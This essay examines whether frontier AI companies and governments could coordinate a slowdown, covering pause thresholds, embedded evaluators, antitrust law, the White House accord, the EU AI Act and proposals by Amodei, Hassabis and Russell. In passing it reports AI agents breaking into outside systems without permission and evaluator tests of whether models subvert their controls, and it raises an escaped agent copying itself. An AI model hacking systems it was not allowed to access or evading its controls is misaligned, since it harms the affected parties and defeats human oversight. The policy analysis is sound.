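Alaga and Schuett did not say how badly a model must fail to trigger a pause, or how similar another company's model must be before that company has to pause too. They wanted a high threshold because pausing is very disruptive, but not one so high that a dangerous model would not trigger a pause.

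The Hugging Face incident in the summer of 2026 showed how far the industry was from such a scheme. OpenAI publicly disclosed it, and deactivated and encrypted the unreleased model involved, which is roughly the second step. No other company is known to have paused a similar model. Nolan reports that several outside experts thought the incident may have crossed the "critical" threshold in OpenAI's safety rules, at which the company had promised to pause development. OpenAI had not confirmed whether the incident crossed that threshold.

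Anthropic had a similar argument with an outside evaluator over a different threshold, a doubling of the speed of AI research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the company's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic put the speed-up at less than a factor of two. In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, and it wrote that a figure above two "seems plausible". METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from that July's models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

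If a deal had required every company to pause once its models were improving twice as fast as before, Anthropic would have been just under the limit by its own estimate of 1.97, and perhaps over it by METR's. More careful measurement could not have settled the matter, because the uncertainty is much larger than the gap between 1.97 and 2. METR's later estimates for Anthropic ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). A usable deal would therefore need somebody with the authority to decide doubtful cases. Otherwise each company would judge itself, and one that wanted to continue could always cite a respectable estimate that put it under the limit.

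### What evaluators can see and publish

Verification has moved further than any other part of a deal. In his September essay, Amodei called embedded evaluators "the key step for verifiability of any pacing commitments". Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a team from METR had started work. It had also signed the White House accord, in which companies promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

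METR has six people at Anthropic, with company equipment and desks. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that they can use nearly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk team, and that the company cannot veto the risk analysis they publish. It can require some redactions, as *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) also notes. The terms were much stricter for *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which METR published five days later but had begun under an older arrangement. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have blocked publication, though it asked for no redactions.

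METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how fast the company was progressing, is close to what a deal would require. Over eleven weeks, METR's staff held about fifteen interviews and examined data on test results, computing power, headcount and the use of AI inside the company, all without payment. In the report, METR said it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic wanted to remove information that could help other developers go faster.

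A rival would therefore have to take METR's word. That may be the right arrangement for a slowdown, because evidence of how a company speeds up its research would be very useful to its competitors. An evaluator can assure rivals that a company kept its promise without revealing how the company builds its models, but the rivals must trust the evaluator completely.

OpenAI has given evaluators less access than Anthropic has. Altman promised on 12 September to match Anthropic, and on 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) called the programme much more restrictive than the access Altman had promised. Transluce, a non-profit research group, wrote in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that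 its access was "not comparable" to an employee's.

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Ongoing, as Amodei promised | Six weeks from early December | Four months |
| What they see | Nearly what Anthropic's own risk team sees | A handful of models, at least one of them unreleased, with their raw reasoning; selected safety tests | Selected models at various stages of training; training data; monitoring systems |
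| What the company can remove | Some confidential information | Non-public information | Confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
| Other limits on publishing | No veto for Anthropic | No results about models used only inside OpenAI | Nothing based on talks with staff unless OpenAI attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| What evaluators may say about the limits | Whether their findings depended on redacted evidence | What access OpenAI refused, and how restrictions affected the conclusions | How redactions or refusals affected the conclusions |

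The rule about internal models would be a serious weakness in any deal to slow down. A company that secretly broke its promise would use a model it had not released, and Transluce could not tell the public what it found in such a model. The safety committee of the foundation that controls OpenAI will receive the full report, but that committee is part of OpenAI's own structure, and competitors would not learn what Transluce found.

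None of the OpenAI assessments is mainly about speed, either. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan to test whether models try to subvert the controls on them and whether anyone would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed this work but thought it fell well short of Altman's pledge. He considered Goodfire's part, which is mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers, closer to contract work. These studies are useful for judging whether OpenAI's models are safe, but Anthropic could not use them to check whether OpenAI had slowed down.

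Some critics doubt that evaluators can check even the company that invites them. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answered "No", because METR has too few staff, has close social ties to the people it assesses, and can do only what Anthropic allows. METR acknowledges the social ties. Its November reports are some evidence against him, since they contradicted Anthropic on a subject that mattered to the company two weeks before it sold shares to the public. But he is right that METR lacks authority, since it can report that a company has broken a promise but cannot force the company to keep it.

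An evaluator inside Anthropic also learns nothing about a company that admits no evaluators. METR came closest to being a mutual auditor in early 2026, when it assessed risks from AI agents at four companies at once. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Neither Musk's company nor any Chinese developer took part.

Outsiders can test the models a company releases and estimate its computing power from its chips and data centres, but they cannot see a model it uses only for its own research. They also cannot see a better training method, which is why they overestimated how much computing power Anthropic's models had needed. A company outside the deal could therefore speed up for months before the others had any evidence, and they might find out only when it released something better than theirs.

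### A penalty for cheating

The simplest penalty is for the others to start racing again. To see whether it would be enough, take the payoffs from the prisoner's dilemma and suppose the companies receive them every month: 4 each while both hold back, 5 for one that races while the other holds back, and 2 each once both are racing. In a deal lasting a year, an honest company gets 48. A company that cheats from the start, and escapes notice for m months, gets

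5m + 2(12 − m) = 24 + 3m.

A company gains by cheating only if the cheating goes unnoticed for more than eight months. METR needed eleven weeks to assess Anthropic, so evaluators with the same access and the right to warn other companies would probably catch a cheat in time.

This calculation assumes that the others can catch up after they discover the cheating. If a few months of secret work on recursive self-improvement gave one company a lead that nobody could close, the others would resume too late. The penalty would also hurt every company, since they would all be back in the race they had tried to leave.

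A fine would better target a company that broke the agreement. Each company could put money into a fund and forfeit it for cheating, or the companies could write damages into a contract. Alaga and Schuett mention contractual liability as one way to enforce a commitment to test models, along with whistleblower programmes and auditors who can demand documents. But American courts generally refuse to enforce illegal contracts, so a company that had to pay could argue that the agreement was unlawful from the start.

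### Antitrust law

An agreement between rival AI companies to slow down might violate Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, which forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits to competition against the harm, but treat a few kinds as illegal "per se", whatever the justification. Felstead explains that agreements to limit output are a classic example, and that a coordinated pause looks very much like one because competitors would be promising each other not to develop or sell new products.

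In 1969 the Justice Department sued American carmakers, accusing them of agreeing to hold back the development of pollution controls, and they settled. AI companies would say that their agreement, unlike the carmakers' alleged one, protected the public, but the Supreme Court rejected a similar defence in 1978. An engineers' association had argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety, because engineers who competed on price would do worse work. The Court called this argument a "frontal assault" on the policy of the Sherman Act. Congress had decided that competition is good, so the engineers could not defend their ban by arguing that competition was dangerous in their profession.

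The risk depends on how the companies design the pause. Alaga and Schuett described four versions of their scheme, and Felstead assessed each:

| Version | How it works | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Each company decides for itself whether to pause, under public pressure | Little |
| Collective agreement | Companies promise each other to pause under set conditions | Highest; a court might find it illegal per se |
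| Mutual auditor | Each company makes a separate contract with the same auditor, whose tests trigger pauses | Lower, but one company's failure still restricts another's output |
| Legal requirement | The law makes companies test their models and pause | Largely disappears |

Without a new law, the legally safest kind of pause is also the least likely to last. Commitments, notification, inspection and penalties make a pause more likely to last, but Felstead points out that they would also help a plaintiff prove that the companies had an agreement.

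Anthropic's June offer, in which companies agree to stop under the same conditions, is close to the legally riskiest version. The delay it announced in November is safe because it acted alone. Pachocki's plan is between the two because, as Kaplan describes it, each company would individually adopt "common limits". American courts do not treat parallel behaviour alone as an agreement, but they can infer one from what competitors have said to each other. The companies have had much of this discussion in public posts, which is safer than a private meeting.

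A company's lawyers could advise against a deal even if they did not expect to lose in court, because a plaintiff who wins an antitrust suit can collect three times the damages, and customers can sue as a class. A friendly federal administration could decline to prosecute, but state attorneys general could still sue.

Felstead suggested two remedies. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could issue guidance explaining when they would judge a safety pause by the rule of reason. In March he had called for new guidance on agreements between competitors, and by late June the agencies had opened a public inquiry into the subject. Several submissions asked them to protect cooperation on AI safety. Companies with a definite plan can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which it says whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. Neither would bind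 the states or private plaintiffs, so the companies would still be taking a risk.

Only Congress could remove most of the legal difficulty. If a statute required companies to stop development when a model crossed a set threshold, they would be obeying the law, so nobody could accuse them of conspiring. Felstead thought this was the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term. In September, Amodei was still citing the legal difficulty as a reason to involve the government.

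Congress could also pass a narrow exemption that let the companies pause together on terms they set themselves. This would require much less of the government than Russell wants, because it would only have to allow a halt rather than impose one. The exemption would be enough if each executive were willing to stop once the others did, as Russell claims. It would not stop a company such as Meta, whose head does not want a coordinated slowdown.

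## What governments have done and could do

The United States could slow down every company Russell was talking about on its own, because all five frontier AI companies are American or have American parent companies. His insistence that governments act together makes more sense for the race between countries, which no country can end by itself. By early December 2026, governments had required some tests and reports and agreed to hold talks, but their main measures did not limit how fast a company may develop AI.

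### What the New Delhi summit agreed

Russell told AFP he had come to Delhi to help governments understand the danger. Four days later, on Saturday 21 February, the summit published its closing declaration. Fortune (2026) reported that it came out a day later than expected and that the United States and China had endorsed it. IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) lists 88 endorsers that weekend and 91 by the following Tuesday. The 91 were 89 countries, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. Britain and Russia were among the countries.

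The declaration committed its signatories to nothing. The participants "take note" of a charter on wider access to AI, which they describe as voluntary and non-binding, and they use similar words for almost every other initiative. On security, they recognise the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures" and note that it would be good to understand the subject better (AI Impact Summit, 2026). In an analysis for the think tank CEPA, Anda Bologa pointed out that the words "risk" and "safety" do not appear in the declaration. That helps explain why so many governments could sign it.

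The three earlier summits also produced only voluntary agreements, but some of those came closer to what Russell wants. At Bletchley Park in 2023, governments including those of the United States and China acknowledged that the most advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. In Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies, among them Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, promised to decide what level of risk would be intolerable and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep it below that level. Each company chose its own level, and nobody could enforce the promise. In Paris in 2025, the United States and Britain refused to sign the final statement. Bologa writes that this was partly because they thought it would slow innovation.

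The American government, which has the most power over the AI companies, rejected Russell's remedy in Delhi the same week he proposed it there. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) lists "the rejection of global governance" among the themes of a speech by Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation.

The summits are also badly set up for negotiating limits. Velasco, Schuler and colleagues attribute the series' limited effect on policy to agendas that change with each host and a makeshift secretariat (*The Future of the AI Summit Series*, 2026). They recommend separate technical meetings so that large public events do not crowd out work on the most advanced AI. Switzerland will host the next summit in 2027.

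### Russell's risk limits

At NDTV's event, Russell asked governments to set an acceptable level of risk for each kind of harm and require developers to show that their systems stay below each limit before going ahead. In testimony to a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023, he had already called for a mandatory off switch for any system that breaks into other computers or copies itself. He also wanted regulators to recall systems that break other rules, for example by helping terrorists make biological weapons.

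A regulator could, for example, allow an AI model one unauthorised intrusion into other computers per million tasks (an invented figure). If the model completes n test tasks without an intrusion, the developer can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below about 3/n, so it would need about three million such tasks to show that the model meets the limit. If the model broke in four times during testing, the developer would need more than nine million tasks. A company that could not show that its model met the limit would have to fix the model and start again, whatever its investors or rivals were doing. Meeting the limit would take time and money, but a careful company could probably do it.

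Russell put the tolerable chance of extinction at between one in 100 million and one in a billion. If the looser figure were a limit per year, the same rule would require 300 million years of operation without a catastrophe. Running a million copies of a model at once wouldn't shorten this to 300 years, because the copies are likely to fail in the same way and so don't count as separate tests. No realistic amount of testing could show that a system meets this limit. The developer would have to argue from the system's design, as engineers do for a nuclear reactor, whose physics they understand.

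Nobody has such an argument for today's AI. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, said in November that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and have not been reliably proven to work for more powerful systems. If a government applied Russell's limit to systems that might cause extinction, it would in effect ban them until somebody found a better method. Such a ban would match the statement Russell signed in October 2025, but a legislator who votes for "acceptable risk levels" may not realise how much those levels would prohibit.

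The obvious weakness of tying licences to the probability of catastrophe is that the probabilities are guesses. Executives' estimates run from 10 to 25 per cent, and a company whose licence depended on its estimate would soon produce a lower one. Russell would put the burden of proof on the developer, so a company that could not justify its estimate would get no licence. This protects the public, provided the regulator has experts who can judge the company's argument.

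### The White House accord

American policy has relied on promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the company signatories as Amodei, Musk, Zuckerberg, Pichai, Huang and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, with no one from Microsoft.

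The accord describes four layers of control. A company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they hack into systems they should not access. An internal team checks that this monitoring works. An outside auditor or evaluator checks it again. An independent board committee receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The original text had no dates. On 3 December the companies agreed to some, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out:

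| What each company should have | By |
|---|---|
| An in-house team that checks the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| An outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| A published plan and timetable for technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Minimum standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| A board committee meeting on whether it is complying | 31 January 2027 |

Stan notes that the pledges are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline. The last promise is weaker than the rest because, in the White House statement quoted by The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, each company "will aim to have" its committee meet by then.

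Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. According to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", while David Sacks thought the companies were now "accepting responsibility". Yet several companies were asking the government to restrain them. About two weeks earlier, Vice-President JD Vance had described the companies as "begging the government to regulate them", as TechRadar reported in *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance*.

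Still, Zuckerberg and Amodei both signed the accord seventeen days after Amodei's first essay, although they disagree about slowing down. The accord may also gain some legal force, because a company that breaks even a voluntary public promise may have misled its customers or investors, which can be illegal. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), advised clients to "think carefully before making voluntary commitments" and to check those commitments against what they tell Congress and regulators. The advice is sensible, but it will probably make companies promise less.

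The accord would slow development only if an auditor found a problem and the company chose to stop while fixing the problem, which no company promised to do under the terms as Mascellino describes them.

### The EU and the American states

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can examine a model, require the developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model's sale or have it withdrawn from the European market. It can also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

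Anthropic's revenue would be $68 billion a year at its third-quarter rate, so a fine of 3 per cent would be about $2 billion. The company has more than $200 billion in hand and could pay it. Losing its European customers could hurt it more, and for longer.

But the Commission's powers apply mainly to models that companies put on the European market. The Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on sale. A developer could keep a new model in California, use it to build the next one, and argue that the EU had no authority over either. The EU can delay a release in Europe and may discourage a company from building a model it could not sell there, but it has no clear power to make an American company stop training.

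Some American states have binding laws too. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, all of which Anthropic supported. He calls them transparency legislation. They require developers to disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents, but none of them limits how fast companies can develop AI. California also requires regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models that companies use only internally, which partly fills the gap in the European law.

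### Talks between governments

When China's president, Xi Jinping, visited Washington in late September, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI. Their official accounts, both quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical, except that the White House wrote "SI", for "super intelligence", where Beijing wrote "AI". The two sides will "exchange views on risks and benefits" and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) gave November as the deadline for the next meeting. The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026).

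An incident channel is for emergencies. If an AI agent from one country attacked a power station in the other, a telephone call might prevent a war, but it would come after the attack, and neither government would have to slow AI development. The nuclear hotline is a mixed precedent. Washington and Moscow agreed to set it up in June 1963 and signed a partial ban on nuclear tests within two months. But they did not limit their long-range missiles until 1972, and their inspectors did not begin visiting each other's missile sites until 1988. Similar delays may be too long for AI, which Amodei expects to overtake people at everything within a year or two.

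Britain has proposed the broadest agreement. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that AI might soon be able to improve itself with little or no human involvement. He wants the G20, which Britain will chair in 2027, to agree a "Manchester Compact" on the principle that humans must always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four "guardrails":

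- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The G20 is a sensible place to try, because the United States, China and the EU all belong to it. The second and third guardrails amount to reports and tests, which some companies already provide. The first guardrail could slow development a great deal if governments took it literally, because a developer that could not reliably step in would have to wait until it could. Burnham did not say what should happen to a developer that went ahead anyway.

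| Measure | Binding? | What it requires | Could it slow development? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Delhi declaration | No | Nothing | No |
| White House accord | No | Monitoring, audits, board oversight | Only if a company chooses to stop over a finding |
| EU AI Act | Yes, in the EU | Tests, risk reduction, incident reports | It can block European sales, but not training elsewhere |
| State laws in California, New York and Illinois | Yes | Disclosure and incident reports | Hardly |
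| US-China dialogue and incident channel | No | Talks and warnings | Not by itself |
| Manchester Compact | Not yet agreed | Human control, openness, independent checks | Possibly, depending on the terms |

### What one country could require

A law that limited AI training in the United States would bind Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI all at once. The company heads would no longer need to trust each other to hold back, and shareholders could hardly blame them for obeying it. If Russell is right that each of them wants to stop but is afraid to go first, Congress could end the race between them without a treaty. Current proposals differ in how much they would restrict.

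In June, Amodei wanted the government to regulate AI models the way it regulates aircraft. An outside body would test every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. In November, Amodei proposed a law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, "speed limits" on AI that improves itself, and pacing. According to VandeHei and Allen, this law would let the government block training as well as release.

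Under the proposal Hassabis made in July, as Semafor summarises it, the United States would set up a standards body, and companies would share each new model with it 30 days before launch. If the body found a major risk, the frontier companies could slow down together. A law requiring them to do so would also solve their antitrust problem. The proposal's weakness is that it covers only models due for launch, so a company need not share a model it never means to sell. Such a model may be the most dangerous one it has, because it can speed up research without any outsider seeing it.

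In the summer, the AI Futures Project published its plan for pacing American companies. The plan starts with simple rules on how companies may use their computing power, then builds up auditing, and moves to risk-based regulation once the government has people who can do it well. Under one option, companies could use AI for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier, which is three times the longest wait Amodei has proposed. A reader objected that the end of training is hard to define, and that new capabilities would build up during the nine months without any real-world experience of how the models behave.

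Senator Bernie Sanders has made the most far-reaching proposal, which would force a pause and make the most advanced AI illegal. It comes closest to the wish Russell attributes to the executives, but it goes well beyond anything they have asked for in public.

| Proposal | Main requirement | Effect on speed |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, June | Outside tests; government can block release | Delays unsafe releases |
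| Hassabis, July | Standards body sees models 30 days before launch | Short delay; a joint slowdown if it finds a major risk |
| AI Futures Project, summer | Limits on computing power and on using new AI for research | Paces research itself |
| Amodei, November | Adds evaluators and a 60- to 90-day wait; government can block training | Paces research, with a shorter wait |
| Sanders | Forced pause; ban on the most advanced AI | Stops work at the frontier |
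| Russell | Proof that each risk is below a set limit | Stops the riskiest systems until someone has the proof |

The AI Futures Project thinks the American government could already require pacing, "with essentially no further preparation and little setup time". A reader who seemed to know the law disagreed. No existing statute mentions training runs or limits on capability. The president might try emergency economic powers, but the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in 2026 that those did not authorise tariffs. He might also try the Defense Production Act, but that law is meant to increase factory production and would be an odd basis for restricting data centres. A new statute would need 60 votes to end debate in the Senate, then an agency, a budget, staff and a year or two of consultation on the rules. The reader expected this to take four to six years. Using its own model, the group predicts that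 AI will automate coding by the middle of 2028.

Another reader replied that Congress can move fast when it is frightened, as when it passed the Patriot Act about six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The reader also thought the executive branch had already bullied Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026 without going through the courts. If so, that is not reassuring, since a government that ignores the law to restrain AI companies can ignore it for other reasons. The speed of emergency legislation is a better argument, and a good reason to draft the bill in advance.

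### Small developers

Sacks objects that audits and evaluators are fixed costs that large companies can absorb and small ones cannot. If compliance cost $20 million a year, to use an invented figure, Anthropic could cover it with less than three hours' revenue, while a start-up with annual revenue of $40 million would have to spend half of it. Such a rule could leave the largest companies with fewer competitors, which would benefit them whether or not they had planned it.

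Amodei's June proposal partly addresses this by exempting models trained with less than a set amount of computing power. But the threshold is hard to set. California's law puts it at 10²⁶ calculations, but Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer. A threshold low enough to cover those models will cover more small companies as computing gets cheaper. One reader of the AI Futures Project's plan mentioned compulsory insurance through a mutual insurer owned by the large companies. Insurance would suit this problem well because premiums can rise with the danger, whereas auditors charge much the same regardless.

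The objection is weakest for limits on training frontier systems, the rules that would slow the race most. A start-up that customises small models does not train such systems, so the limits would barely affect it and may give it time to catch up.

### China

A ban or speed limit in the United States would not bind Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Huawei. One reader of the AI Futures Project's plan thought it "virtually hands the keys to the kingdom to China", and added that if AI is as dangerous as the group fears, it matters even more that the West wins. This objection applies most strongly to Sanders's ban, and less to pacing, as long as the delay is no longer than the American lead, the size of which is disputed. It barely applies to audits and incident reports, since they can go on while training continues.

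Bauschard's point about control also applies to this argument. A country that builds the most advanced AI first does not win if it cannot control that AI.

The part of Russell's conclusion that holds up best is that a lasting halt needs China. Another reader wanted a body like the United Nations and a treaty modelled on the one against the spread of nuclear weapons. A sceptic replied that mutual inspection of nuclear missiles began only in 1988, after decades of negotiation, when everyone knew what the weapons could do and Mikhail Gorbachev led the Soviet Union. Talks on AI have none of those advantages yet. But the United States has far more computing power than China, so it could slow its own companies first and still have something to bargain with.

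### Power in the hands of the state

A government that can stop a training run can also decide who gets advanced AI. Another critic of the AI Futures Project's plan recalled how governments behaved during the pandemic and thought they would use the new powers to gain more. The critic considered the National Security Agency best suited to regulate AI, but did not want it to have any more power over Americans. This objection is strong because it doesn't depend on AI being harmless. Letting a president choose who may build AI becomes more dangerous as AI becomes more powerful.

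Amodei shares this worry, and warned in his June essay that a fully automated drone army might obey unlawful orders that trained soldiers would refuse. He would limit the government's blocking power to the four dangers he lists, add protections against political favouritism, and perhaps let private organisations do the testing under government inspection. The effectiveness of those protections would depend on the courts and officials who apply them.

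Under an executive order of 2 June, the federal government reviews frontier models through a voluntary, confidential framework. The *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), organised by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, asked Trump in September to publish the framework. Officials who work in private with a handful of companies have more room for favouritism than officials who must follow a published law and defend their decisions in court, so a narrow statute could reduce the danger that the critics fear.

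Lawmakers could also begin by giving government inspectors a legal right to enter AI companies, like the one bank examiners have. Anthropic can withdraw METR's access whenever it likes, and it would be most tempted to do so when a finding was about to hurt the company. A legal right of entry would let the state see what companies are doing without letting it choose which of them may continue.

### A "Chernobyl-scale disaster"

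Russell said that one chief executive regarded a Chernobyl-scale disaster as the best case, because governments would then regulate AI. The remark implies that nothing smaller would lead them to do so.

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government admitted it two days later, after a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. On 26 September, governments adopted two treaties. One obliges a country to warn others of an accident that could send radiation across borders, and the other covers emergency help. The Convention on Nuclear Safety, which deals with the safety of power stations, followed in 1994 and took effect in 1996. Its members review each other's reports, and it has no penalties. Italy closed its nuclear plants after a referendum, but Ukraine kept the last of Chernobyl's other reactors running until 2000.

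Chernobyl led to binding international rules. The first came quickly, but they covered warnings, which the United States and China have already begun to arrange for AI without such a disaster. Rules on building and running reactors took ten years, and no treaty halted the industry. Chernobyl did not produce the kind of worldwide limit that an executive might expect one terrible AI accident to bring.

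In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, partly melted down without killing anyone, and the American nuclear regulator paused new operating licences for most of a year. It could do so because it already existed and no plant could open without its permission. No American agency has that power over AI, so if an AI disaster happened now, Congress would have to create one quickly.

The AI incidents of 2026 have tested the second prediction. OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' systems, Anthropic reported four cases in which its models had entered outside systems without permission, and Meta disclosed an incident of its own. The White House accord that followed included a clause about models that hack. VandeHei and Allen found "no new laws" eleven weeks after Amodei's September essay. The EU's powers are binding, but legislators set their start date in 2024, before the incidents.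 In Britain, Burnham promised to pass a cyber security bill after an attack on the work and pensions ministry that he thought AI had assisted. The bill covers data centres and essential services but would not limit AI development.

The unnamed executive has been right so far about smaller incidents, but it may be too early to judge. Less than six months have passed since the summer, and there was an election in that time. Congress took about eight months to pass new accounting rules after Enron collapsed. The law firm WilmerHale expects the new Congress to investigate AI companies more closely from January.

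Calling a Chernobyl-scale disaster the "best case" also assumes that it would stay that size. Unlike a burning reactor, an AI agent that has escaped its developer's control might copy itself to other computers. A chief executive who believes that only a catastrophe will make governments act has good reason to try harder to persuade them before one happens. Amodei has promised "substantial financial backing" for his June proposals, which is more useful than waiting.
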